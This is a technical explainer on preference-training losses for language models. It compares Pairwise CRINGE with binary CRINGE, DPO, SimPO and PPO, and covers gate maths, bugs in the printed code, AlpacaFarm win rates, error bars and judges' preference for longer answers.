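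Written comments may be a better source of feedback than clicks. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected users' complaints and corrections from real conversations and asked models to revise the criticised reply, with or without the comment. Gemini 3 Flash addressed the user's complaint in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

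A language model judged whether each revision had addressed the complaint, but on these real conversations its judgments agreed only weakly with a human check. The researchers got clearer evidence by adding known errors to good replies. In this test, the automatic judgments matched human ones well, and comments raised the share of repaired replies from 86.3% to 95.6% for the larger model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the smaller one. However, both the errors and the user comments were artificial.

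Automatic judges often failed to detect the improvement. In the real conversations where only the revision with the comment had fixed the problem, a strong language model chose that revision 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that this is why earlier researchers considered such feedback unhelpful. A reward model used as the only measure of progress could also miss such improvements.

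They also used a model to sort the comments and found that only 48% applied to every user who might ask the same question. Many of the others were personal, such as a request for a vegan recipe after the chatbot had suggested an ordinary one. Some of the thumbs-down messages that crowdworkers rated good may likewise have suited most people but not the person who clicked. Researchers can often recognize such cases from a comment, but not from a click alone. BlenderBot 3 asked some users what it should have done better, and Xu and colleagues released the answers with the rest of the data, but they didn't use them to train BlenderBot 3x.

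## Extending the loss to preference pairs

Binary CRINGE needs a good or bad label on every response, but a preference pair provides only a comparison. The simplest way to convert a pair is to label the preferred response good and the rejected one bad. *Some things are more CRINGE than others* uses this conversion as a baseline. Its own method, Pairwise CRINGE, keeps the binary loss but multiplies it by a gate that falls towards zero as the model favours the preferred response more strongly.

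### What a good or bad label throws away

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and a labeller prefers "The capital of Australia is Canberra" to "Canberra", which is also correct. After the conversion, binary CRINGE lowers the logit of "Canberra" at the start of the reply and raises the logit of a sampled alternative, which could be "Sydney". If both responses were wrong, cross-entropy would still train the model to imitate the preferred one.

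Afanasyev and Iov (2026), who introduced *SLIME*, a later loss for preference pairs, observe that rejected responses are often fluent and partly correct, and that suppressing them too hard can damage the model's grammar and reasoning.

The conversion also discards which responses were compared with each other, because binary CRINGE adds up a separate term for each response. If labellers preferred A to B and C to D on the same prompt, the loss is the same as if they had preferred A to D and C to B. If they ranked three responses A, B, C, then B wins one pair and loses another, so it gets both the positive and the negative label.

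Finally, the binary penalty does not depend on how the model ranks the pair. Even if the model is already far more likely to write the preferred response than the rejected one, training still penalises every token of the rejected one.

### The margin and the gate

Pairwise CRINGE first measures the model's current preference:

margin = log p(preferred response) − log p(rejected response)

Both probabilities are conditional on the prompt, and the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A negative margin means that the model is more likely to write the worse response. The margin then sets the gate, which scales the whole binary loss:

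gate = σ((b − margin) / tau)

Pairwise CRINGE loss = gate × (cross-entropy on the preferred response + alpha × CRINGE loss on the rejected response)

The gate is half open when the margin equals b. Tau controls how gradually it closes, so a small tau makes it act almost like a switch.

The preferred sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the rejected sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" share their first five words, which cancel out. The margin is therefore the logit of "Canberra" minus the logit of "Sydney". In the earlier five-token example these were 2 and 3, so the margin is −1. The table shows the gate for this pair and for several other margins, under the three combinations of b and tau that the paper used.

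| Margin | b = 0, tau = 10 | b = −10, tau = 10 | b = −10, tau = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.993 | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| −20 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 1.000 |
| −10 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| −1 (Canberra and Sydney) | 0.525 | 0.289 | 0.0001 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.00005 |
| +10 | 0.269 | 0.119 | 0.000000002 |
| +50 | 0.007 | 0.002 | practically 0 |

With b at −10, the gate is half open only when the model is about 22,000 times more likely to write the rejected response than the chosen one. The Canberra pair in the last column therefore gets almost no training, although the model still prefers the wrong answer. A threshold of −10 is less extreme for longer responses, whose margins are often in the tens because small differences add up over many tokens.

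The gate therefore also depends on length. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −1 in both responses, and the preferred response has 120 tokens while the rejected one has 80. The margin is −40 and the gate is open. If the shorter response is preferred instead, the margin is +40 and the gate is shut. Pairwise CRINGE would train the model on the first pair but not the second, which could push it towards longer replies. The paper doesn't report the length of its models' replies.

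A related loss provides some evidence that this matters. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) trains on the difference between the average log-probabilities of the two responses. When totals were used instead, the Mistral model wrote long, repetitive text, and its length-adjusted win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. The effect may be weaker in Pairwise CRINGE, because SimPO trains only on this difference, whereas Pairwise CRINGE also imitates the preferred response token by token.

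Because the gate multiplies both terms, it also ends the imitation of the preferred response once the margin is large enough. SLIME uses almost the same gate, with b at 1 and tau at 0.4, but keeps the likelihood term for the preferred response outside it, so the model keeps imitating that response after the gate has closed. SLIME also adds a penalty when tokens in the rejected response become very improbable.

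### Two paths for the gradient

The loss is a product, so its gradient has two parts. Training can lower the loss by improving the token-level terms, or by raising the margin so that the gate closes. If L stands for the binary loss inside the brackets, one step of gradient descent combines

- the ordinary binary CRINGE update, multiplied by the gate, and
- an update that raises the margin, multiplied by L × gate × (1 − gate) / tau.

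The first path works on individual tokens, while the second uses only the total probabilities of the two responses, raising one and lowering the other. *Some things are more CRINGE than others* therefore describes the method as combining token-level losses, such as unlikelihood, with sequence-level methods, such as DPO and PPO.

The paper doesn't compare the sizes of the two paths, but the formulas allow an estimate. Suppose the preferred response has 100 tokens with an average cross-entropy of 1, so L is about 100. Let the margin be −10, with b = −10, tau = 10 and alpha = 0.01, as in the first round on human preferences. The gate is then 0.5, and the multiplier on the second path is 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 10, or 2.5. For a token in the rejected response with a probability of 37%, the second path lowers its logit by 2.5 × 0.63, or about 1.6. The CRINGE term lowers it by at most alpha × gate, or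 0.005.

So the gate pushes this token down over 300 times as strongly as the CRINGE term does. Near the threshold, Pairwise CRINGE is mostly a sequence-level method with some imitation of the preferred response.

The balance changes where the gate is flat. With tau at 1 and a margin of −50, the gate is fully open and small changes in the margin hardly affect it, so the second path vanishes. This leaves full cross-entropy on the preferred response plus a CRINGE term with a weight of 0.005 or 0.01. For the pairs that the model ranks most wrongly, training is therefore close to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response.

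These calculations cover only one token and one step. Because the weights are shared, small but consistent updates could have a larger effect than the calculations suggest. None of the paper's experiments removes the CRINGE term while keeping the gate, so it is unclear how much that term contributes.

The paper also tests a hard-margin variant, which replaces the sigmoid with a step:

hard gate = 1 if margin ≤ b, otherwise 0

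A step function has zero gradient on both sides of the threshold, so it removes the second gradient path. Each pair gets either the full binary CRINGE update or no update. The hard version had the lower win rate, and the paper suggests that the missing gradient may be the reason.

### DPO and its reference model

DPO also trains on the margin, but it measures progress from a fixed starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to maximise the reward minus beta times the KL divergence from a reference model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the reference is normally a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning. The best possible model for this goal has a known form:

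p(response) = p_ref(response) × exp(reward / beta) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

reward = beta × log(p(response) / p_ref(response)) + beta × log Z

Z would be very expensive to compute, because it sums over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses to a prompt have the same Z, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore train the language model directly on the pairs:

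DPO loss = −log σ(beta × (margin − reference margin))

The reference margin is the margin computed with the frozen model. The two are equal at the start of training, so every pair has a loss of 0.69.

The gradient shows how similar the two methods are. DPO raises the margin of each pair with a force of beta times

σ(beta × (reference margin − margin))

This is the Pairwise CRINGE gate with tau equal to 1/beta and b equal to the reference margin. Rafailov and colleagues' default beta of 0.1 corresponds to a tau of 10, the value used in two of the four Pairwise CRINGE runs on instruction data. In these terms, DPO uses the reference model to set a separate threshold for each pair, while Pairwise CRINGE uses one threshold for all pairs.

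Some limit of this kind seems to be necessary. Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising the log-probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the rejected one, with no weighting. Asked to summarise Reddit posts, the resulting model repeated the word "when" dozens of times. They call this baseline unlikelihood, but its push on a token grows as the token becomes less probable, whereas the pushes of Welleck and colleagues' loss and of CRINGE fade. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against unlimited penalties than against CRINGE.

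### Relative and absolute margins

DPO's threshold can be poor when the reference model favours the rejected response. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call the problem "premature satisfaction" and give an example with beta at 1, a reference margin of −3 and a current margin of −1. The model still prefers the rejected response, but its margin is 2 higher than the reference's, so DPO's weight on the pair has already dropped to 0.12.

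Language models often assign a higher probability to the rejected response than to the preferred one. In UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, Yuan and colleagues found a negative reference margin in about 45% of pairs, meaning the reference model gave the rejected response the higher probability, even though that model had already been trained with SimPO. Meng and colleagues found that DPO left the rejected response with the higher average log-probability in roughly half of the training pairs. People use the trained model without the reference, so improving on the reference has limited value if the trained model still gives the worse response a higher probability.

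Pairwise CRINGE uses the absolute margin, but whether this solves the problem depends on b. With b at 0 and tau at 1, the gate for Yuan and colleagues' example would be 0.73, and training would continue at nearly full strength. With b at −10, the gate would be 0.29 when tau is 10 and 0.0001 when tau is 1. With the published settings, training on a wrongly ranked pair can therefore stop even earlier than it does with DPO.

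Yuan and colleagues' own solution keeps the reference but sets its margin to zero whenever that margin is negative. With otherwise identical settings, the model ranked 60.4% of evaluation pairs correctly, up from 55.9% with DPO. An automatic judge preferred its answers to the DPO model's 55.9% of the time. These modest gains from one run suggest that the reference is a hindrance on some pairs, but they don't show that it is useless on the others.

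Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this remedy is vulnerable to mislabelled pairs. If a label is wrong and the reference model ranks the pair correctly, ignoring the reference means training harder on the error. Pairwise CRINGE has the same weakness, since its gate gives the most weight to pairs where the model's ranking most strongly contradicts the label.

### Training without a reference model

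Pairwise CRINGE has no reference model, so the developer does not have to run a second model on every response. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO, which also has no reference model, took about 20% less time and used about 10% less memory than a standard DPO implementation. They were training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on eight H100 GPUs. DPO could match SimPO's memory use by running the reference model separately from training, though most implementations don't. Pairwise CRINGE should save a similar amount, apart from the little extra computation needed to find and sample alternative tokens, but its paper gives no timings for DPO.

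Training a model to widen the margin between preferred and rejected responses can make it drift, at the expense of its other abilities. DPO discourages this with a reference model. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the reference model builds the KL constraint into DPO's loss, so DPO needs no separate penalty. Pairwise CRINGE has neither a reference model nor a KL penalty. Its paper reports no sign of degradation without a KL term, but says that adding one might help in some settings.

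Meng and colleagues give a similar account of SimPO. With proper tuning, they saw no collapse, and the trained model stayed reasonably close to the original. They credit a low learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of language models. But they warn that training without a reference model could in principle reach a low loss while the model's text degenerates. *Pre-DPO* (2025) states that SimPO carries a higher risk of catastrophic forgetting (the loss of earlier abilities), but cites Meng and colleagues for this.

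A reference model does not guarantee stability either. Afanasyev and Iov cite earlier work showing that DPO can overfit when preferences are deterministic: the implied reward grows without limit and the KL constraint loses its effect. They also note that a margin-based loss can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability falls faster. Pairwise CRINGE is partly protected against this because its cross-entropy term separately rewards raising the probability of the preferred response.

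Other features of the method limit drift. The gate ends training on a pair once its margin is well above b, and with b at −10 this happens early. Each run on instruction data lasted at most 1,000 updates. The second round restarted from the supervised fine-tuned model, whereas the 2022 loop appears to have continued from the previous round's weights. A developer who trains for longer, or carries weights over between rounds, has less reason to rely on the paper's results and should test general abilities during training.

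### Settings

The appendix to *Some things are more CRINGE than others* lists the settings for its instruction-following experiments with Llama-7B. Some runs used human preferences and others used preferences simulated by language models. The first round of training used the original pairs. For the second, the trained model wrote four responses to each new prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst as an additional pair. All CRINGE runs drew the alternative token from the model's five most likely tokens.

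| Method and preferences | Round | Alpha | b | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary CRINGE, human | 1 | 0.005 | none | none |
| Binary CRINGE, human | 2 | 0.01 | none | none |
| Hard margin, human | 1 | 0.005 | −10 | none |
| Hard margin, human | 2 | 0.01 | +10 | none |
| Pairwise CRINGE, human | 1 | 0.01 | −10 | 10 |
| Pairwise CRINGE, human | 2 | 0.005 | −10 | 1 |
| Pairwise CRINGE, simulated | 1 | 0.005 | 0 | 10 |
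| Pairwise CRINGE, simulated | 2 | 0.01 | −10 | 1 |

The alpha values are the most surprising, at about a hundredth of the 0.5 to 5 that Adolphs and colleagues used in 2022. The paper reports that small values worked best but doesn't explain why. The gate can't be the whole reason, because binary CRINGE has no gate and also worked best with the same small alpha on the same data. The data is a more likely cause. The negative examples in 2022 were toxic, contradictory or unsatisfactory replies, whereas a rejected response may be perfectly good, and here there was one for every preferred response. Under the simplified balance described earlier, an ordinary word that is equally common in both kinds of response would settle at a probability of 50% with alpha at 1 and 99% with alpha at 0.01.

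The paper reports that tau has to be of the right magnitude and compares it with beta in DPO. The bias b mattered less. Changing it from 0 to −10 in the first round on human preferences raised the win rate by about one point. Tau also changes the effect of b, as the gate table shows.

A developer with different data should check the margins before choosing b or tau. Computing them for a few hundred pairs with the supervised fine-tuned model takes minutes. If nearly all the margins fall on one side of b and tau is small, the gate will be either open or shut for almost the whole dataset.

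### The printed code does not match the equation

The margin equation uses the total log-probability of each response, but the code in the appendix divides that total by the number of tokens. With b at −10, this changes what the gate does. For example, if two pairs of 100-token responses have margins of +50 and −50 under the equation, those margins fall on either side of b. Under the code, the margins are +0.5 and −0.5, which are both above b.

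| Tau | Margin | Gate with totals | Averaged margin | Gate with averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +50 | practically 0 | +0.5 | 0.00003 |
| 1 | −50 | 1.000 | −0.5 | 0.00007 |
| 10 | +50 | 0.002 | +0.5 | 0.26 |
| 10 | −50 | 0.982 | −0.5 | 0.28 |

With totals, the gate separates the two pairs almost completely. With averages, a tau of 1 closes the gate for both pairs, so the model would barely train. Raising tau to 10 gives both pairs about the same gate value, so the method would behave like binary CRINGE with a smaller step.

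The paper doesn't discuss the difference, but its experiments probably used totals, as in the equation. The first round of the hard-margin experiment used b = −10, so it trained only on pairs with a margin of −10 or less. An averaged margin that low would mean that the tokens of the preferred response were typically 22,000 times less likely than those of the rejected one. Hardly any real pair would qualify, so the model would have stayed much as it was. Yet this run had a clearly higher win rate than supervised fine-tuning alone. The conclusion that the experiments used totals is an inference from the published settings, and if those contain a misprint, the experiments could have used averages.

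Using average log-probabilities instead of totals, for instance to reduce the effect of length, requires rescaling both b and tau. For two responses of 100 tokens each, dividing both settings by 100 gives the same gate, so b changes from −10 to −0.1 and tau from 1 to 0.01. Meng and colleagues made a comparable adjustment for SimPO. They recommend a beta of 2 to 2.5 with averages, while DPO commonly uses 0.1 with totals.

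Reading the listing line by line turns up further problems:

- It takes one set of logits and uses it for both responses. The responses no longer share a context once they diverge, so each needs its own set.
- It calls a function named "_compute_cringe_loss", but the listing defines that function as "_compute_contrastive_loss". The definition also lacks a colon, so Python would reject the file.
- It multiplies a column of gates, one per pair, by a flat list of token losses from the whole batch. PyTorch would accept this and multiply every gate by every token's loss. In a batch of two pairs, one with an open gate and one with a shut gate, both would then train at half strength once the code averages the results.

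The last problem is the easiest to miss, because the code would run and the loss would probably fall. However, the same listing fixes the padding bug in the 2022 code.

These faults are in the printed code and need not have been in the code behind the experiments. The listing is best treated as a sketch, and the equations as the definition of the method. A working version would do the following for each pair:

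1. Run the model on the prompt with the preferred response, and again on the prompt with the rejected response.
2. Add up the log-probabilities of the response tokens in each run, leaving out the prompt and padding, and subtract to get the margin.
3. Compute the gate from the margin, and let the gradient flow through it.
4. Compute cross-entropy from the first run's logits and the CRINGE loss from the second run's.
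5. Multiply both by that pair's own gate, with alpha on the CRINGE part.

The listing's defaults also need changing. None of the reported instruction runs used its combination of alpha = 1, k = 1, b = 0 and tau = 1. Before training, the gate is worth checking by hand on two pairs, one that the model ranks correctly by a wide margin and one that it ranks wrongly. If the two gate values are nearly equal, the margin and the settings are probably on different scales.

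## Comparing Pairwise CRINGE with DPO and PPO

*Some things are more CRINGE than others* uses Pairwise CRINGE to train GPT-2 Medium to stop repeating itself and Llama-7B to follow instructions. In the main instruction-following results, Pairwise CRINGE beats both DPO and PPO, but it had two rounds of training and DPO had only one.

### A second round with preference pairs

The first round uses the original preference pairs and needs no reward model. For the second round, the model from the first round writes four responses to each new prompt, and the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest form a new pair. Training then restarts from the supervised fine-tuned model on the old and new pairs combined.

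The 2022 loop reused its original prompts, which may be why its second round did worse on unseen topics. New prompts should reduce that risk.

Choosing the best and worst of four also makes the new labels more reliable, because the reward model is less likely to get the order wrong when the scores are further apart. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the two chosen responses are on average 2.06 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.13 for two random responses. But the scores only rank the responses against each other, so four bad responses still produce a pair, and the loss trains the model to imitate the least bad one.

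None of these steps depends on the loss, and the same paper also applies them with the DPO loss, calling the result iterative DPO. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) credit that paper with introducing the method, which they adapted in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* by having the language model score its own responses.

### Reducing repetition in GPT-2 Medium

The repetition test needed no human labels. GPT-2 Medium, fine-tuned on web text to predict the next sentence, wrote two continuations of each passage. One used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and often gets stuck in loops. The other used beam search with a rule that blocks repeats. The dataset contained the 49,285 pairs in which the greedy continuation repeated a 3-gram (three consecutive tokens) from itself or the passage. In each pair, the beam search continuation counted as the preferred one.

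At test time, every model used greedy decoding without blocking. The table gives the average number of repeated 3-grams per continuation and the F1 against the human text, on the 0–100 scale used for the earlier tests.

| Text | Repeats | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.892 | n/a |
| GPT-2 Medium after supervised fine-tuning | 15.21 | 11.65 |
| Binary CRINGE, round one | 1.18 | 11.25 |
| Pairwise CRINGE, round one | 1.39 | 12.36 |

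Both losses removed over 90% of the repeats in one round. Binary CRINGE removed slightly more but lowered F1 below the starting model's score, while Pairwise CRINGE raised it. Removing repeats should raise F1 by itself, because a repeated word takes up space and rarely matches the reference a second time. Binary CRINGE must therefore have made the text less like the human continuations in some other way.

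The gate may explain the difference. A model usually assigns very high probability to its own repetitive greedy text, so most pairs probably start with a negative margin and an open gate. The gate closes as the model learns, whereas binary CRINGE keeps penalising the ordinary words in the rejected text.

The second round raised F1 for both CRINGE losses, though binary CRINGE still scored no higher than the starting model. Pairwise CRINGE and DPO ended close to the human level of repetition, with binary CRINGE slightly behind. Pairwise CRINGE also had a slightly higher F1 than DPO, but this advantage may come from extra training, since the paper describes two rounds for the CRINGE models and doesn't mention a second round for DPO.

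A program can count repeats exactly, so the main result of this test doesn't depend on a judge's taste. However, the test covers only one fault in one small model.

### The AlpacaFarm benchmark

The second task used a benchmark from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), by Dubois, Li and colleagues. They had fine-tuned Llama-7B on 10,000 instructions with good answers. This model then wrote two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions, and 16 crowdworkers chose the better one. The benchmark also includes 20,000 instructions without answers and a reward model trained on the crowdworkers' choices. Pairwise CRINGE and iterative DPO used both for their second round.

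The test has 805 prompts from five public collections. For each prompt, a judge compares the model's answer with one from Davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, with the two shown in random order. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the model's answer. The judge is a pool of 13 simulated annotators, made by running GPT-4, ChatGPT and Davinci-003 with different prompts and settings.

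Dubois and colleagues found that this judge agreed with the majority vote of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, about as often as another crowdworker did (66%). Its ranking of whole systems had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking.

The judge can still rank two similar systems in the wrong order. It put a model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples 2.5 points above the one fine-tuned on 10,000, but crowdworkers put the first model 3.6 points below the second.

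Crowdworkers also gave most of these models higher win rates than the simulated annotators did. The PPO model trained on human preferences won 55.1% of comparisons when crowdworkers judged them but only 48.5% when simulated annotators did. The results below all come from simulated annotators, so the 55.1% is not comparable with them.

### Win rates with equal training

These are the results with human preferences.

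| Method | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Binary CRINGE | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| Hard-margin CRINGE | 47.8% | 49.9% |
| DPO | 50.2% | 53.6% (iterative DPO) |
| Pairwise CRINGE | 52.0% | 54.7% |

The supervised fine-tuned model that all these methods started from won 36.7%. PPO, which does not train in rounds of this kind, won 48.5%.

The paper's main table shows Pairwise CRINGE 4.5 points ahead of DPO, but it compares two rounds of Pairwise CRINGE with one round of DPO. With equal training, Pairwise CRINGE leads by 1.8 points after one round and 1.1 after two. The second round added 2.7 points to Pairwise CRINGE and 3.4 to DPO, so most of the 4.5-point lead comes from the extra round rather than the loss.

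PPO is most comparable to the second-round results, because it also used a reward model and the 20,000 extra instructions. Pairwise CRINGE beat PPO by 6.2 points and iterative DPO beat it by 5.1, so most of the advantage over PPO was not specific to CRINGE.

The comparison with binary CRINGE supports the pairwise extension more clearly. In round one, both versions started from the same model and used the same pairs, and Pairwise CRINGE led by 6.1 points. Its lead was 7.0 points in round two. Binary CRINGE after two rounds still scored below DPO after one.

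The hard-margin results suggest that most of the improvement came from the smooth gate. The hard gate beat binary CRINGE by only 1.9 points in round one, and the smooth gate added another 4.2. The smooth gate's extra gradient may not explain all 4.2 points, because the smooth gate also trains to some extent on pairs that the hard gate leaves out.

### Simulated preferences

AlpacaFarm also provides preference labels from its simulated annotators. Dubois and colleagues reversed a random 25% of these labels to imitate the inconsistency of human labellers.

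| Method, simulated preferences | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n reranking | 45.0% |
| Binary CRINGE, round one | 45.6% |
| PPO | 46.8% |
| DPO | 46.8% |
| Pairwise CRINGE, round one | 50.6% |
| Pairwise CRINGE, round two | 54.5% |

Pairwise CRINGE did almost as well here as with human preferences. This is some reassurance about mislabelled pairs, which its gate can weight heavily.

After one round, Pairwise CRINGE led DPO by 3.8 points, about twice its lead with human preferences. However, this DPO result comes from a single run by Dubois and colleagues, and the table has no iterative DPO result to compare with the 54.5%.

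The same benchmark includes an approximate control for binary CRINGE. Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned the starting model on only the preferred responses from the simulated pairs, which left its win rate almost unchanged at 36.6%. Binary CRINGE, which also trains on the rejected responses, reached 45.6%.

That would be a suspiciously large benefit from negative examples. In the instruction-following runs whose settings the paper lists, alpha was at most 0.01, so binary CRINGE should have been very close to ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses. Different teams trained the two models, so differences in learning rate or training length could account for some of the gap. A run of the CRINGE code with alpha at zero would have settled this, but the paper doesn't report one.

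### How much a 1.1-point lead means

The 805 prompts are a sample of all the prompts people might write, and another sample would give different win rates. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score made up of wins and losses:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With a win rate p near 50% and n = 805 prompts, the standard error is about 1.8 points for one run. Dubois and colleagues report nearly the same figure for their models. If iterative DPO and Pairwise CRINGE were each run once on separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the difference would be √2 times as large, or 2.5 points, and a lead of 1.1 points would be less than half a standard error.

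The actual comparison was more precise than that, for two reasons. Both models answered the same prompts, and a prompt that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so part of the error cancels:

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The paper doesn't publish the results for individual prompts needed to calculate the covariance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares many models and finds that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two models on the same questions is about the same as that of one model's score. By this rule of thumb, the standard error of the difference here would be about 1.8 points instead of 2.5.

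The paper also averages three seeds for each method. This reduces the error from sampling different answers to the same prompt, but not the error from using only these 805 prompts. Averaging would reduce the 1.8-point error to 1.0 if all of it came from sampling answers, and would leave it at 1.8 if all of it came from the choice of prompts. Wang finds that sampling answers usually contributes more, so the true value is probably in the lower half of that range.

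The threshold for significance at the usual 95% level is therefore somewhere between 2.0 and 3.5 points. Pairwise CRINGE's leads over DPO in round one (1.8 points) and over iterative DPO (1.1 points) are both below that range. Pairwise CRINGE was ahead both times, but the two results share the same test prompts and original pairs, so the second adds little independent evidence. Its leads over PPO, binary CRINGE and the hard-margin version are all larger than 3.5 points. The 2.7-point gain from a second round of Pairwise CRINGE is within the range.

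The PPO result, like the others, is an average over three seeds, but the paper only evaluated an existing PPO model, so the seeds can only have changed the sampled answers or the judge's decisions. If the seeds were used the same way for the other methods, the averages don't show how much a win rate would change if training were repeated.

### Who tuned each method

Dubois and colleagues trained the PPO model. They tuned its KL penalty separately for human and simulated preferences, adjusted other settings for stability, and found that performance usually peaked early in training. PPO was the best of the training methods they tested on human feedback. However, they had limited computing resources, and the Pairwise CRINGE paper did not try to improve on their model.

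Their DPO run on simulated preferences used a beta of 0.1 and one pass through the data, and they don't describe trying other values. The Pairwise CRINGE paper trained its own DPO and iterative DPO models on human preferences. Its appendix lists alpha, b and tau for each round of CRINGE but no beta for DPO, so it is unclear how much beta was tuned.

Searching for the best settings can produce a small lead by chance. If a developer tried four equally good settings on the test prompts, with three seeds each, and reported the best, luck would add about one point to the win rate. That is nearly all of Pairwise CRINGE's lead over iterative DPO. AlpacaFarm has a separate set of 2,000 validation examples for choosing settings, but the paper doesn't specify which prompts were used. The gain of about one point from changing b could also be due to chance.

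No method clearly takes less compute to train. Dubois and colleagues' PPO model reached its peak in under two hours on eight A100 GPUs, and their DPO run took under three hours on four. The Pairwise CRINGE paper reports under three hours for a typical run on up to sixteen. A second round also requires generating 80,000 new responses. Dubois and colleagues generated four times as many in about four hours on eight GPUs, so this step would add roughly an hour at the same speed.

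### Longer responses and the judge

A model can also raise its win rate by writing more. In AlpacaFarm's comparisons, the simulated annotators preferred the longer answer 64% of the time, and people 62%. Longer answers are often more complete, so this preference is not purely bias.

Training on the benchmark's preferences made responses much longer. The supervised fine-tuned model averaged 278 characters, and PPO models trained on human preferences averaged between 496 and 683, depending on when training stopped. Dubois and colleagues saw that these longer answers still contained invented facts, and were unsure whether the models had become more accurate.

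The Pairwise CRINGE paper doesn't report how long any model's responses are. It limits responses to 300 tokens, or very roughly 1,200 characters of English, which leaves room for answers much longer than PPO's.

Pairwise CRINGE may produce long responses because its second round trains the model to imitate the highest-scoring of four responses. When Dubois and colleagues applied similar selection to the supervised fine-tuned model, the chosen responses averaged 479 characters, 73% longer than the model's usual output. They sampled these responses at a higher temperature, which may account for part of the increase. The gate could strengthen the effect if the experiments used total log-probabilities, as in the paper's equation, because it would then tend to stay open when the preferred response is longer. This would not apply if they used averages, as in the printed code. DPO uses totals but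 subtracts the reference model's margin, which removes much of the dependence on length.

A small difference in length could explain Pairwise CRINGE's 1.1-point lead over iterative DPO. If length alone caused the judge's 64% preference for longer answers, a model would win 64% of prompts when its answer is longer than Davinci-003's and 36% when it is shorter. Each additional percentage point of prompts with a longer answer would then raise the win rate by 0.28 points, so Pairwise CRINGE could gain its lead by having the longer answer on 32 more of the 805 prompts than iterative DPO. This is an upper estimate of the effect of length, since some longer answers win because they are better.

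Later work on iterative DPO found that responses can quickly grow longer over several rounds. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), responses after three ordinary rounds averaged 5,600 characters, nearly three times as many as GPT-4's. They included meaningless repetition, and the model's win rate was far lower after a correction for length. When training included a length penalty, the win rate was about 50% with or without the correction. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tested a less effective penalty, which shortened responses only from 1,709 to 1,613.

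Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) introduced the correction in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, using the same 805 prompts with a newer judge and comparison model. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the prompt. They then recalculate the win rate with the length difference set to zero. GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be brief and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. The corrected rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the correlation with a ranking of models based on users' votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

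The preference for longer text varies with the judge and the task. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that four judges chose the longer of two news summaries 74% of the time, a rate that fell to 57% once all summaries had nearly equal lengths. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared answers with expanded versions about 2.8 times as long. Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models tended to prefer the expanded version, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one.

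*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges with one set of instructions on one benchmark and found almost no correlation between answer length and verdict for any of them. A newer judge might be less sensitive to length, but the Pairwise CRINGE results came from the 2023 benchmark, which clearly favoured longer answers.

Length probably matters less for the comparison with PPO, since PPO's answers were also long and would have gained from the same preference. It matters more for the lead over iterative DPO, which is small enough that a slight difference in length could explain it. Using human judges would not remove the problem, because crowdworkers preferred longer answers nearly as often as the judge did. Anyone repeating the comparison could report average lengths with no extra effort and apply the regression to the judge's existing decisions.

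## Choosing a loss for the feedback available

The kind of feedback a developer has rules out many losses. A reward model widens the choice because it can label new outputs, which the developer can then use as good responses, bad responses or preference pairs.

### Good responses only

With no bad responses to train against, the CRINGE penalty is zero and the objective is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This option needs the fewest resources, with one model in memory and no labeller, but it can make bad responses more probable along with good ones.

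If software can check the answers, a developer can produce the missing negatives. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, did this with GSM8K, school mathematics problems with known answers. They had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems and sorted them by whether the final answer was correct. Fine-tuning on human-written solutions raised test accuracy from 55.6% to 63.5%, fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 65.2%, and training on pairs of correct and wrong solutions raised it to 73.1%. Fine-tuning on twice as many correct solutions, without the wrong ones, reached only 66.9%, so the wrong solutions helped in a way that extra correct ones did not.

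*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) also reports a large benefit from wrong answers, which improved accuracy much more than right ones during a critical phase of training. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B on questions with correct answers and another on questions with incorrect ones, then compared the two copies' likelihoods to choose answers to multiple-choice questions. But this method only chooses among existing answers, which is easier than changing what a model writes.

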